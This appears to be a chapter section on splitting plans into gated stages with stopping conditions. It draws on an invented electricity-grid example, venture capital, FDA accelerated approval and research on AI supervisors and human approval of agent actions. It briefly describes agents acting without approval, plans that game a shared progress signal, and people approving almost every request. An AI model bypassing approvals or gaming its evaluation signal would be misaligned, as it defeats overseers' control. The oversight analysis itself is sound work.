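US law has long required federal agencies to report something similar. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency that proposes a major action with significant environmental effects must prepare a statement covering "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources" that the action would involve. Congress added the word "Federal" in 2023, so the duty now appears narrower. The agency can still approve the action whatever it reports, and this wording doesn't require it to say who could reverse part of the action or how much that would cost.

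An overseer can ask for those details on a single sheet. The answers below are for the electricity plan, and all the facts and figures are invented.

| Question | Answer for the electricity plan |
|---|---|
| What must someone undo? | Remove the new software and equipment, reinstall the old software, update its network data and retrain staff |
| Who can do it? | The operator's engineers in year one; after that, increasingly the old supplier |
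| By when? | Before the old supplier's support contract ends in year four |
| At what cost? | About 17 million after one year, 20 million after three and 31 million after five |
| What can't anyone restore? | The team's lost experience, customers' trust after a serious blackout, and the time spent |

The third answer shows that support would end a year before the overseer could tell whether the change had succeeded. Before approving anything, the overseer could ask the operator to fix this by extending the contract.

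The cost estimates assume that the operator spends 8 million on equipment and 12 million on software and training. Both lose value evenly over ten years. Following Kermani and Ma's average for electricity and gas, the operator recovers half of the equipment's remaining value, but nothing on software and training.

| Cost, in millions | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
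| Loss on equipment | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Loss on software and training | 10.8 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Reinstalling the old software and retraining staff | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| Running both systems during the return | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Compensating others who adapted to the change | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 17.4 | 20.2 | 31.0 |

The loss on what the operator bought falls from 14.4 million to 8 million, while the cost of restoring the old arrangement rises from 3 million to 23 million. The first two rows are relatively easy to estimate from accounts and resale data. The other three are much less certain, so the overseer should ask for a low and a high figure for each, preferably from engineers who don't work for the proposer.

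The sheet can also help the overseer decide whether to pay for an easier return. Suppose the operator could keep the old software up to date and a few engineers trained for 1 million a year. If that reduced the cost of reinstalling and retraining in year five from 15 million to 3 million, the operator would spend 5 million over the five years and save 12 million if it had to go back. Ignoring discounting, this would be worthwhile if the chance of having to go back in year five were more than 5 ÷ 12, or about 42%. A lower chance might be enough if the new system could cause blackouts, because the upkeep would also let the operator switch back sooner.

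## Dividing a plan into stages with conditions for continuing

On the estimating sheet for the electricity plan, the cost of reversing the plan rises from 17.4 million after one year to 31 million after five. An overseer can use estimates like these to decide where to split a plan into stages. The operator first does the work that is cheap to undo, and the overseer decides on the rest once some evidence is available.

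### Placing the first gate

The overseer can set up the first gate in five steps.

1. Go through the plan in order and find the first step that would be costly to undo.
2. Place a gate immediately before that step.
3. Choose an early signal that will be available by then.
4. Write down, before any work starts, which results will stop the plan.
5. Name the person who will decide, and give that person control over something the next stage needs.

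The first costly step in a plan may be signing a contract. In the electricity plan, engineers might point to the day they switch off the old software, but the operator could sign a contract for equipment across the whole network a year earlier. The conditions for continuing should be checked before that contract is signed.

The early signal should bear on the most likely causes of failure, which here are storms and staff who can't work with the new software. A year's use in one district could test for these problems, which would not arise in a demonstration in the supplier's laboratory. The overseer should also be wary of a measure that the proposer already optimises. Chen and colleagues warn that the step-by-step signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. A wrong assumption could then lead an AI to propose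 a flawed plan and also make that plan do well on the signal.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) recommends specifying one observable condition for expanding a pilot to full deployment and another for ending it. Without such a rule, a pilot can become a recurring expense. The electricity overseer might stop the plan if staff have to override the new software in more than one switching operation in 50, or if the software loses track of the network during a storm. The rule should also cover missing evidence. If no serious storm arrives that year, the overseer should extend the first stage or stop, because the software hasn't been tested in one.

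A named decision-maker also needs the power to stop the work. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for approving the actions of AI agents, explains how a reviewer can lose that power. The person who approved a change to shared code used to hold the credentials for making it. Now the agent may hold them while the person reviews the change elsewhere, so the change can go ahead without approval. The design places each approval directly before an irreversible action, and software checks for a valid approval record before acting.

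Withholding money can serve the same purpose. *That Thing Venture Capitalists Do* (Berlin, 1998) describes how venture capitalists, who fund young companies in return for part ownership, provide only enough to reach the next stage. Early funding might pay for a prototype, which shows that a design works but not that anyone will buy it. A company that misses its objective runs out of money unless the investors decide to provide more. The electricity overseer could similarly withhold the budget for the main contract until the gate.

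### What a gate is worth

Suppose the electricity plan costs 100 and yields 220 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. (These units are arbitrary and separate from the figures on the estimating sheet.) The overseer puts the probability that it is good at 0.6. Committing to the whole plan now is worth

0.6 × 220 − 100 = 32

Alternatively, the operator could spend 20 on running the new software in one district for a year, then 90 on the remaining work. Staging costs 10 more in total because the supplier has to send its team twice and staff have to run two systems. If the first stage revealed for certain whether the plan was good, the operator would spend the 90 only on a good plan, and staging would be worth

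−20 + 0.6 × (220 − 90) = 58

These sums leave out discounting, any money the operator could recover after stopping, and harm to people outside the operator.

A real signal makes mistakes. Let q be the signal accuracy, the probability that the signal classes the plan correctly, and assume it is the same for good and bad plans. Continuing with a good plan gains 130, and continuing with a bad one loses 90. Staging is then worth

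−20 + 0.6 × q × 130 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 90 = 114q − 56

| Signal accuracy | Value of staging | Difference from committing now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58 | +26 |
| 80% | 35.2 | +3.2 |
| 77% | 32 | 0 |
| 70% | 23.8 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 1 | −31 |

The break-even accuracy comes from setting 114q − 56 equal to 32, which gives q = 88 ÷ 114, or about 77%.

At 50%, the signal is no better than a coin toss. An overseer who knew this would ignore it and continue regardless, which is worth 132 − 110 = 22. That is better than following the signal but 10 less than committing now, because a gate with an uninformative signal adds only cost. Between about 68% and 77%, the overseer should follow the signal once it arrives, but would have done better to commit at the start.

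The overseer can use the same figures to decide whether to continue at the gate. The operator has already spent the 20 by then, so the overseer should continue if the probability that the plan is good, multiplied by 220, is more than 90. This requires a probability above 41%. If the signal is 80% accurate, a good result raises the probability from 60% to 86%, so the overseer should continue. A bad result lowers it to 27%, so the overseer should stop.

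How much staging helps also depends on how confident the overseer was at the start. If the probability of a good plan were 0.4, committing now would lose 12 on average, so the overseer would refuse. Staging with an 80% accurate signal would gain 10.8 on average, making the plan worth trying. If the probability were 0.9, committing now would gain 98 on average, while staging would gain only 97 even with a perfect signal.

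If staging also delayed the benefits enough to reduce their value by a tenth, to 198, the break-even accuracy would rise to about 87%.

The overseer will rarely know the accuracy precisely, but can estimate it by counting how often the first-year results of similar projects agreed with their eventual outcomes. If they agreed in eight cases out of ten, the best estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Ten cases are too few to tell whether the signal's accuracy is above the break-even level. The case for staging is more secure if the first stage is cheap or if stopping would avoid a much larger loss.

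Adding gates also increases the chance of stopping a good plan. If each gate has an 80% accurate signal and their errors are independent, a good plan has only a 51% chance of passing three gates. An overseer who adds gates for safety should therefore check how many good plans the new gates would stop.

### Defining stages by acceptance conditions

A stage needs a clear end. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking the Residual* that people who test AI agents should define each stage of a long task by an acceptance condition, something that must be true when the stage is finished, rather than by a number of turns or tool calls. For the electricity plan, "twelve months in one district" is only a duration. An acceptance condition might be that control-room staff restored supply after a simulated line failure without the supplier's help, and that engineers then switched the district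 back to the old software within four hours.

A proposer's existing test suite may be a poor basis for deciding whether a plan should continue. Peng and colleagues mention an audit by Huang and colleagues that compared an automated judge's verdicts on agents' work with test results. The two disagreed in 1.4% of cases when the tests were handwritten for the task, but in 32.4% when the tests came from existing code changes. If the judge was always right, those tests were only about 68% accurate.

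The overseer should also check what a stage has changed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a program called EffectMatch, which compares the lasting changes an agent has made with the outcome someone approved, and lets later work continue only if they match. In tests on 12 business tasks, the program let every correct run through and rejected the wrong outcome in all 39 combinations of task and fault, each tried three times. Such a check can reveal that an operator installed the software in two districts after getting approval for one, but not that a plan carried out exactly as approved was a bad one.

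### Why passing every stage doesn't prove that the whole works

Peng and colleagues imagine an agent that has to make four independent repairs to a piece of software and succeeds at each with a probability of 80%. Even if working on one repair doesn't make another any harder, the chance that all four succeed is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

If the agent completes the full task only 10% of the time, something beyond the accumulation of ordinary errors has gone wrong. Earlier edits may have left the code in a worse state, or the agent may have lost track of its goal. Peng and colleagues propose measuring the gap as

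horizon residual = log(expected success ÷ observed success)

The residual here is ln(0.41 ÷ 0.10), or about 1.41. A residual of zero means that the agent does as well on the whole task as its results on the separate stages predict. A positive residual means that it does worse than predicted, but doesn't show why.

The four repairs are hypothetical, but Peng and colleagues also collect real comparisons. In ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 software problems arranged in 100 chains, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the later failures, 318 of 663, were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code.

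Another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, has 98 milestones in seven software projects. Agents scored about 80% or more when they attempted each milestone from a clean starting point, but the best score for continuous work was 38.03%. In one project, an agent's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Peng and colleagues caution that nobody has combined the separate scores into a prediction for the continuous task, so some of the drop could be ordinary accumulation of errors. An overseer who saw only the separate scores would still be far too optimistic about continuous work.

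The electricity plan could have the same problem. The new software might pass in each district and still fail when one storm hits them all, or when experienced staff are spread too thinly to help their colleagues. The operator should therefore test several districts together, with the settings and staff that the earlier stages left in place. The accuracy in the worked example also has to refer to the whole plan, because a pilot that perfectly predicts one district's performance may predict the network's no more than 70% of the time.

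Peng and colleagues also distinguish the number of stages from dependency depth, which is the length of the longest chain of stages that each depend on the one before. Renaming a hundred independent variables takes many stages but has almost no depth, while changing a database's design, then its storage, then the programs that use it takes few stages but has more depth. An early mistake is more dangerous in a deep chain, so the overseer should put the most demanding checks on the stages that the most later work depends on.

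### Continuing other work during a review

A gate doesn't have to stop the whole plan. While the overseer considers the main contract, engineers can keep correcting errors in the network data, which both the old and the new software need.

*AutoSwarm* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating groups of AI agents, gives a useful rule. Accepting a result releases only the work that now has everything it depends on. If the requirements change, the earlier acceptance no longer counts and someone has to assess the result again. Suppose the electricity supplier issues a major new version of the software after the first district has passed. The overseer would then hold any work that relies on the pass until the district has tried the new version, but engineers could keep correcting the data.

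Someone also has to keep track of the held step. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes software that saves the full details of an agent's request, sends them to an approver, and lets the agent do other tasks while it waits. If the approver agrees, the agent resumes from the same point with the same details. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents, also lets independent actions proceed, but it limits how many held actions can build up.

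A saved request can go out of date while it waits. EffectMatch therefore ties each approval to the current state of the system and to a single execution. An operator should have to ask for approval again if the network has changed since the overseer approved an order for equipment.

Some work can start before the overseer approves the held step but is useful only if that approval eventually comes. Staff can take courses on the new software while the overseer reviews the main contract, but the courses are wasted if the plan stops. In the worked example, an 80% accurate signal leads the overseer to continue 56% of the time and stop 44% of the time. Running courses that cost 5 before the result is known therefore wastes 2.2 on average. It is worthwhile only if it saves time worth more than about 3.9 when the plan goes ahead. Correcting the data doesn't have to meet this condition, so the operator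 should do it first.

### Piloting compared with waiting

The first stage of the electricity plan is a pilot, but the overseer could wait instead. Tewari compares running a pilot with waiting in a mathematical model of a firm that can also deploy an AI system immediately. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI companies, and may hold investments that the subject affects. The paper contains no data on real firms, but its mathematics doesn't depend on the author's interests.

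The model has two dates. The firm's surplus from using the system in one period is A × k × m, where A is the importance of the task, k is the firm's own skill and m is the quality of the available technology. Deployment costs I, which the firm can't get back. The future quality of the technology, M, is uncertain. At the later date, a firm that has waited sees M and deploys only if that is profitable:

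value of waiting = δ × E[max(A × k × M − I, 0)]

Here δ (delta) is a discount factor and E means the expected value. A pilot costs c and raises the firm's skill by ℓ:

value of a pilot = −c + δ × E[max(A × (k + ℓ) × M − I, 0)]

Subtracting one from the other shows that a pilot is better than waiting only if its cost, c, is less than the discounted expected benefit of the extra skill gained from it.

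In Tewari's numerical example, A is 1, k is 0.8, ℓ is 0.4, I is 2, δ is 0.95 and c is 0.12. If M turns out to be 2.4, a firm that waited would get a surplus of 1.92, which is less than the cost of 2, so it doesn't deploy. A firm that ran a pilot gets a surplus of 2.88, so it deploys and gains 0.88, or about 0.84 in today's terms, for a pilot that cost 0.12. If M turns out to be 1.5, neither firm deploys, and the firm that ran the pilot loses the 0.12 it spent.

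The next table averages over the possible values of M. The second column is the share of later improvements that a system installed today could incorporate without paying the full deployment cost again.

| Expected future quality | Share of improvement absorbed | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
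| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

When expected quality is 1.4, the extra skill is worth only about 0.02, so the pilot is worse than waiting. At 1.8, the skill is worth about 0.22 and the pilot is better than waiting, but deploying now is better still if the installed system can incorporate more than about 48% of later improvements. An overseer can therefore sometimes do more by insisting on a system that is easy to upgrade than by adding a stage.

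Tewari stresses that the skill has to remain useful when the technology changes. A firm may learn almost nothing it can use later from a polished demonstration. In the electricity pilot, better network data and practice in handling failures would still be useful with another supplier's software, but knowing one product's menus wouldn't.

The model treats the pilot's lesson as a known increase in skill, so it leaves out what the electricity overseer most wants, evidence about whether the plan is good. Tewari acknowledges this omission. The worked example can supply the comparison. Suppose another operator is already using the software, and its results will reveal in a year whether the plan is good. The overseer could wait and then spend 100 only on a good plan, which is worth

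0.6 × (220 − 100) = 72

This is better than the 58 for a perfect pilot, ignoring the cost of delay. If the other operator's experience were only 80% accurate as a guide, waiting would be worth 49.6, less than a perfect pilot. The overseer should therefore ask, before approving a pilot, what it will show that the operator couldn't learn more cheaply from someone else.

### Staged funding in venture capital

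Venture capital is a useful test case because staged funding is standard and investors often can't tell in advance which companies will succeed. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, illustrate the reasoning with a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is −$10, so no one should fund it outright. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of a positive result, and a positive result means that the project has a 10% chance of success. After a positive result, the project is worth

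0.1 × 10,000 − 110 = 890

Investors should therefore pay for the test if it costs less than 10% of $890, or $89.

Even after a positive result, nine projects out of ten fail. The test is still valuable because it never rejects the rare success. Rejecting one would cost $9,890, while funding a failure costs only $110. In the electricity example, the losses from the two mistakes are much closer, at 130 and 90. The condition for continuing should reflect how the two losses compare, so an overseer should be stricter than a venture capitalist when a bad plan could black out a city.

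Actual returns are also very uneven. Kerr and colleagues studied US companies that received their first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for investors. The 6% that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of the total gross return. Kerr and colleagues had to estimate the final value of many companies, but report that the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions.

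They also obtained the scores that partners at one successful venture capital firm gave each company when they first invested. The correlation between these scores and the eventual returns was 0.1. The comparison covers only companies the firm funded, so the partners may have been better at rejecting hopeless proposals. But they were very poor at predicting which of the funded companies would do well, so the opportunity to stop later was more valuable.

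In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) used a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies to study where investors check most often. Investors monitored companies more frequently in industries with fewer tangible assets, more research and development, and higher market values relative to book value. This fits the evidence on resale, since a failed company with little equipment leaves investors with little to sell. By the same logic, the electricity overseer should place gates closer together for spending on software and training.

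Kerr and colleagues compared new companies that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997 with others matched on industry, starting year and initial employment. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed companies had closed, compared with 66% of the others. But the surviving venture-backed companies employed 364% as many people as their whole group had at the start, compared with 67% for the survivors in the other group. This doesn't show that staging caused the growth, because venture capitalists also choose promising companies and help to run them, and the comparison doesn't include any that they funded all at once.

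Staging works badly when even a small test is expensive. Kerr and colleagues report that venture capitalists largely withdrew from renewable energy production because companies had to build large plants to find out whether their technology was viable. Simulation can sometimes help. Terrapower, a nuclear energy company, used supercomputers to model a reactor instead of first spending several billion dollars on a power plant. The electricity operator could similarly simulate storms. Suppose the simulation costs 5 and does none of the installation work, so the operator still has to spend 100 if it continues. The break-even accuracy is then about 69%, compared with 77% for the district trial, so a somewhat less accurate signal can be the better choice if it is cheap enough.

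Investors and companies also have to agree on what happens at the next gate. Berlin explains that some contracts specify both the objectives and the consequences of missing them, while others rely on an unwritten understanding. In *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts*, Bienz and Hirsch (2005) studied 464 funding rounds in 290 German companies and found that whether the parties fixed milestones in advance or negotiated each round separately depended partly on who was likely to have more bargaining power when the company next needed money.

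The electricity operator could lose bargaining power after the pilot, because its staff will have learned one supplier's software. If the supplier then raised the price of the remaining work from 90 to 110, staging with an 80% accurate signal would be worth 24 instead of 35.2, which is less than committing at the start would have been worth. The operator should agree the price of the second stage before it begins the first, while it can still choose another supplier.

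## Whether overseers stop a plan when they should

A gate is worth paying for only if the overseer acts on what it reveals. In the worked example for the electricity plan, staging with an 80% accurate signal was worth 35.2, assuming that the overseer always stops after a bad result. An overseer who always continued would get only 22. Let f be the probability that the overseer really does stop after a bad result. Staging is then worth

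22 + 13.2 × f

Committing to the whole plan at the start was worth 32, so staging is better only if f is above about 76%. With a perfect signal, the value of staging becomes 22 + 36 × f, and f only has to be above about 28%. Both thresholds assume that failures to stop are random. If the bad plans have the most determined backers, f has to be higher.

Few overseers know their own f, but researchers have measured something like it for AI supervisors, software developers, drug regulators and investors.

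### AI supervisors watching other agents

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether one AI model can correct another's mistakes just before they become irreversible. The worker, a small language model, did office tasks for a simulated online retailer. For example, it might have to work out the refund for a late delivery despite an outdated policy, two customers with the same name and a false claim in the customer's message. A program then checked whether every refund, cancellation, email and stock change was correct.

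The supervisor watched a recorded run step by step. Before each refund, cancellation, email or stock adjustment, and before the worker declared the task finished, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it with another. It could intervene only once per run and couldn't send the worker any instructions. Nobody told it whether the run would fail.

A worker sometimes recovers without help, so success after an intervention doesn't prove that the intervention helped. To account for this, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to its exact state before the chosen action, substituted the supervisor's replacement action, and let the same worker continue. They did this five times, then five more times with the worker's original action. They call the second set a placebo because the worker goes through the same restart but gets no help.

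effect = share of continuations that succeed after the replacement − share that succeed after the original action

In one failed run, the worker had sent a customer an incomplete email. Several models that studied the run afterwards rewrote the email, and the worker then succeeded five times out of five, compared with one out of five for the placebo, an effect of +80 points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and the worker failed every time. The worker succeeded three times out of five in the placebo runs, which kept its original refund, so the correction was harmful (−60 points) and not merely useless.

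The live test covered 87 runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success. The net gain in the table is the average effect over all 87, minus 5 points for each intervention to account for the disruption.

| Supervisor | Net gain | Effect on failing runs | Interventions in 62 failing runs | False alarms in 25 good runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 | 59 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 | 62 | 3 |
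| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 61 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 | 62 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 | 62 | 3 |

The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run, but raised the success rate in those runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points. Noticing a problem seems to have been easier than finding the one action that would fix it. The scoring gave no credit for halting a run that was going to fail, although in practice a halt might prevent much of the harm. The electricity overseer has an easier job in this respect, because refusing to sign the main contract doesn't require knowing how to fix the plan.

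DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a small model that anyone can download, and its score as a supervisor was statistically indistinguishable from the top score. It had been the worker in 41 of the 62 failing runs, so it was mostly correcting its own mistakes. It had acted without extended reasoning as a worker but reasoned at length before each decision as a supervisor. An overseer may therefore not need to be a stronger model than the worker, at least for mistakes of this kind.

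### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Canale and Soulis also gave 13 models the complete record of each failing run, told them that it had failed, and asked for one correction. The best model scored 51.3 points and the worst 32.3, though no difference between any two models was statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. Four of the 13 had also been live supervisors, and three of those showed no detectable difference between their live and after-the-fact scores. The fourth, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 30.6 live and 45.2 afterwards, a gap of 14.5 points after rounding, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 23.

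GPT-6.1 Sol could also have acted live at the steps where it made 90% of its after-the-fact corrections. The gap between live and after-the-fact results therefore isn't explained by the rule that a live supervisor can act only before an irreversible step, while a model studying a failure afterwards can choose any step. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to use its single live intervention early, and in 81% of failing runs it made the worker read a document or an order, compared with 41–48% for the other supervisors. The worker still had to make the decision and could repeat the mistake. Waiting as long as possible isn't a solution either, since GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 when the researchers forced it to place its after-the-fact correction at the last step.

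An organisation that picks supervisors by how well they explain past failures could therefore pick the wrong ones. It should test them on live decisions and include some good runs in the test.

The results come from one simulated office, small workers that made honest mistakes, and five supervisors. An agent that was trying to deceive its supervisor would be a much harder case. Canale and Soulis also selected failures that the workers repeated reliably. Most of the good runs came from one strong worker that produced none of the failures, so a supervisor could have scored well by recognising that worker's style. To check this, the researchers added six good runs from the weaker workers. Supervisors raised fewer false alarms on the weaker workers' good runs than on the strong worker's.

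The share of runs that fail matters more for anyone who wants to use such a supervisor. In the test, 71% of runs failed. If only 5% failed and the supervisor intervened in all of them, Claude Haiku's false-alarm rate of 1 in 25 would mean that about 57% of interventions were in runs that needed one. At GPT-6 Luna's rate of 8 in 25, only about 14% would be. False alarms did almost no damage in the simulated office, because the worker usually finished the task anyway. Halting half-finished work on an electricity network could do much more damage.

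### People who approve almost everything

Human overseers see many more good requests than bad ones, which makes it hard to stay alert. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command or change something. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the same agent presents for approval. Plans may contain more to disagree with, though people also seem to read them more closely.

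Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, a permission request showed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

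The decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. It could also be that the testers who had already answered 50 requests were people who click quickly. The testers had no project of their own at risk, so developers might be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, an f of 5% or 17% is so far below 76% that the gate in the worked example would waste money.

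By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Because users can turn requests off, a rule that triggers too many requests can protect less than one that triggers few. In the replay of old agent runs, the reversibility rule that covered the most attacks produced about 1.6 requests per run, so a person supervising 31 such runs would reach about 50 requests.

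The figures are a reason to give people fewer, larger decisions, such as whether to accept a whole plan or sign a main contract, and to leave routine commands to an automated check. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. An overseer can also adapt the experiment's method by having a colleague occasionally slip in a request that reviewers should reject. The colleague counts how often reviewers catch these requests and doesn't carry out any that they approve. The overseer can then estimate f before a real failure occurs.

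### Drugs that stayed on the market

Drug regulators make far fewer decisions and have months to think about each one. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious illness based on an early signal, such as shrinking tumours. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. If the trial fails or the manufacturer doesn't complete it, the FDA can withdraw the approval. The accelerated approval programme, which has run since 1992, is therefore a staged plan with a stopping condition.

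*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) followed 167 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 had gained regular approval, 31 had lost their approval and 34 were still pending. Half of the withdrawals took longer than 3.83 years. Twelve uses were withdrawn for lack of benefit, ten because of concerns about safety or effectiveness, and nine because the company never supplied the confirmatory data.

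These delays include the time needed to run the trial, so they don't measure how long anyone ignored bad results. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* comes closer to measuring that, for five cancer uses that lost their approval. Before the failed trials were published, the drugs accounted for 35.5% of new treatments for the cancers concerned. Between publication and withdrawal, they still accounted for 15.7%. Doctors responded to the evidence before the approvals were withdrawn, but many patients still started on the drugs after a trial had failed to confirm a benefit.

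Overseers can also let a plan continue when the evidence they required is missing. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of the 67 US cancer approvals still awaiting confirmation in its sample had passed their deadline. Among 23 withdrawals, the average delay was 5.0 years and the longest was 10.1. Withdrawals are rarer outside cancer. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covered 57 approved uses up to 2018. One in five of the confirmatory trials failed to meet the FDA's requirements, but the FDA withdrew only one use for lack of effectiveness, more than 11 years after approving it.

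The strongest pattern in the data is that decisions come sooner when the confirmatory trial has already begun. The table combines the withdrawal figures above with those in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

| Median years from accelerated approval to | Trial under way at approval | No trial under way |
|---|---|---|
| Regular approval | 2.78 | 5.59 |
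| Withdrawal | 3.81 | 7.31 |
| Either outcome | 2.98 | 5.98 |

The early start may not cause the whole difference, because companies with promising drugs may start their trials sooner. Part of the difference arises almost automatically, since trials that start earlier tend to finish earlier. Recruitment is probably another cause. *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, an analysis by the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, points out that patients have less reason to join a trial once they can get the drug without it.

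The FDA may also struggle to act on a negative result. Some companies give up an approval voluntarily, but a company can contest the withdrawal instead. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* argues that withdrawing a drug is in some respects considerably harder for the FDA than approving one. It describes Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, which the FDA approved in 2011 and tried to remove after its confirmatory trial failed.

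In December 2022, Congress changed the timing of confirmatory trials and the procedure for withdrawing approval. The FDA can now require the trials to be under way before approval, or to start within a set time afterwards. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, the agency will set the conditions for the trials by the approval date, and these may include enrolment targets and other milestones. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* explains that under the new withdrawal procedure, the company gets notice, an explanation, and the chance to have a meeting and appeal in writing, and the public can comment. The company no longer has a right to an oral hearing.

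Withdrawals were already getting faster before the reform, so it is too early to credit the reform with the change. Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025) report in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* that the median time to withdrawal for cancer uses fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. Some of that fall could be an artefact, because a drug approved in 2020 hasn't yet had nine years in which to lose its approval.

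The electricity overseer can copy the part with the best support by having the decisive test begin before the operator is committed. Engineers would start recording outages and staff errors under the old software before the pilot, so that a comparison is ready at the gate. The overseer could also let approval expire unless someone renews it, so that missing evidence doesn't count in the plan's favour. But expiry must leave the network safe, and an electricity network can't run without control software. Only the approval for expansion should therefore expire, and the operator should keep the first district running on whichever system works.

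### Stopping conditions that people renegotiate

An overseer can also avoid stopping a plan by changing the condition for stopping. RAPS reports that in 2017 the cancer drug Tecentriq failed its confirmatory trial for one use, treating a cancer of the urinary tract. That failure was supposed to end the approval for this use, but the FDA accepted a second trial as a replacement and left the approval in place. The manufacturer, Roche, gave up the approval before the second trial had reported on survival, partly because newer treatments had appeared. Accepting another trial may have been reasonable, since one trial can miss a real benefit.

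Management scholars have argued about whether this problem defeats option reasoning altogether. Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), compare corporate projects with financial options. The holder of a financial option can't influence the share price, and the option expires on a fixed date. A company that funds a new technology can influence the result by working on it longer, and if one group of customers rejects the product, the company can look for another. No single failure proves that every version of the project would fail, so its supporters can always ask for one more attempt. Adner and Levinthal conclude that option reasoning suits projects whose goals and stopping conditions the company can fix in advance. A company that fixes them gives up whatever it might have discovered by changing course.

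Rita McGrath, Walter Ferrier and Aubrey Mendelow disagreed in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* (2004). They see the difficulty of abandoning projects as a problem for managers to solve rather than a limit on where options reasoning applies. They also think a small early investment is valuable partly because managers may find an unplanned use for it.

The main question is whether organisations can make themselves stop. In *Throwing Good Money after Bad?* (2007), Isin Guler found that US venture capital firms became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more funding rounds, even when the expected returns didn't justify continuing. These firms should be good at stopping, since their own returns depend on it. Some of the decline is to be expected because the worst companies drop out early, but Guler attributes the rest to politics inside the firms and pressure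 from outside them.

This supports Adner and Levinthal's worry, but the drug data partly support their critics, since decisions came sooner where the deciding trial was already under way. An overseer can draw on both views by fixing the conditions for the current plan and treating any changed version as a new proposal. Suppose the electricity software loses track of the network during a storm, and the supplier offers an improved version. The overseer would stop the plan as agreed, then compare the new version with every other use of the remaining money. The operator could still use what it learned, but the supplier couldn't extend the old approval by promising an improvement. If internal politics make stopping difficult, as Guler's account suggests, someone who didn't champion the original plan should make the comparison.

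### When a later decision-maker would choose worse

The calculations so far treat the overseer at the gate as an imperfect version of whoever set up the gate. In the simple models, an extra option can't do harm, because its holder can ignore it. But it can do harm if it passes to someone with different aims or worse judgement.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a forum post, argues that the option to let later generations decide whether humanity should continue is useless in the futures where it matters most. Some people cite this option as a reason to ensure humanity's survival even if nobody knows whether its future will be good, since later generations can decide with more knowledge. According to the post, if the future contains suffering on an enormous scale, the people or machines in control probably lack either the wish or the ability to stop it. The post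 quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most of the harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, and such agents would decide worse than people could today.

Lukas Gloor, whom the post also quotes, makes the argument but doesn't take it that far. He thinks option value still makes survival noticeably more important, because later generations will know more about the world and may see risks differently. One commenter objects that the post's title could lead readers to conclude that keeping options open doesn't work in general. Another says the case for doing so is strongest when the same person will hold the options later, although even that person's ideals may change.

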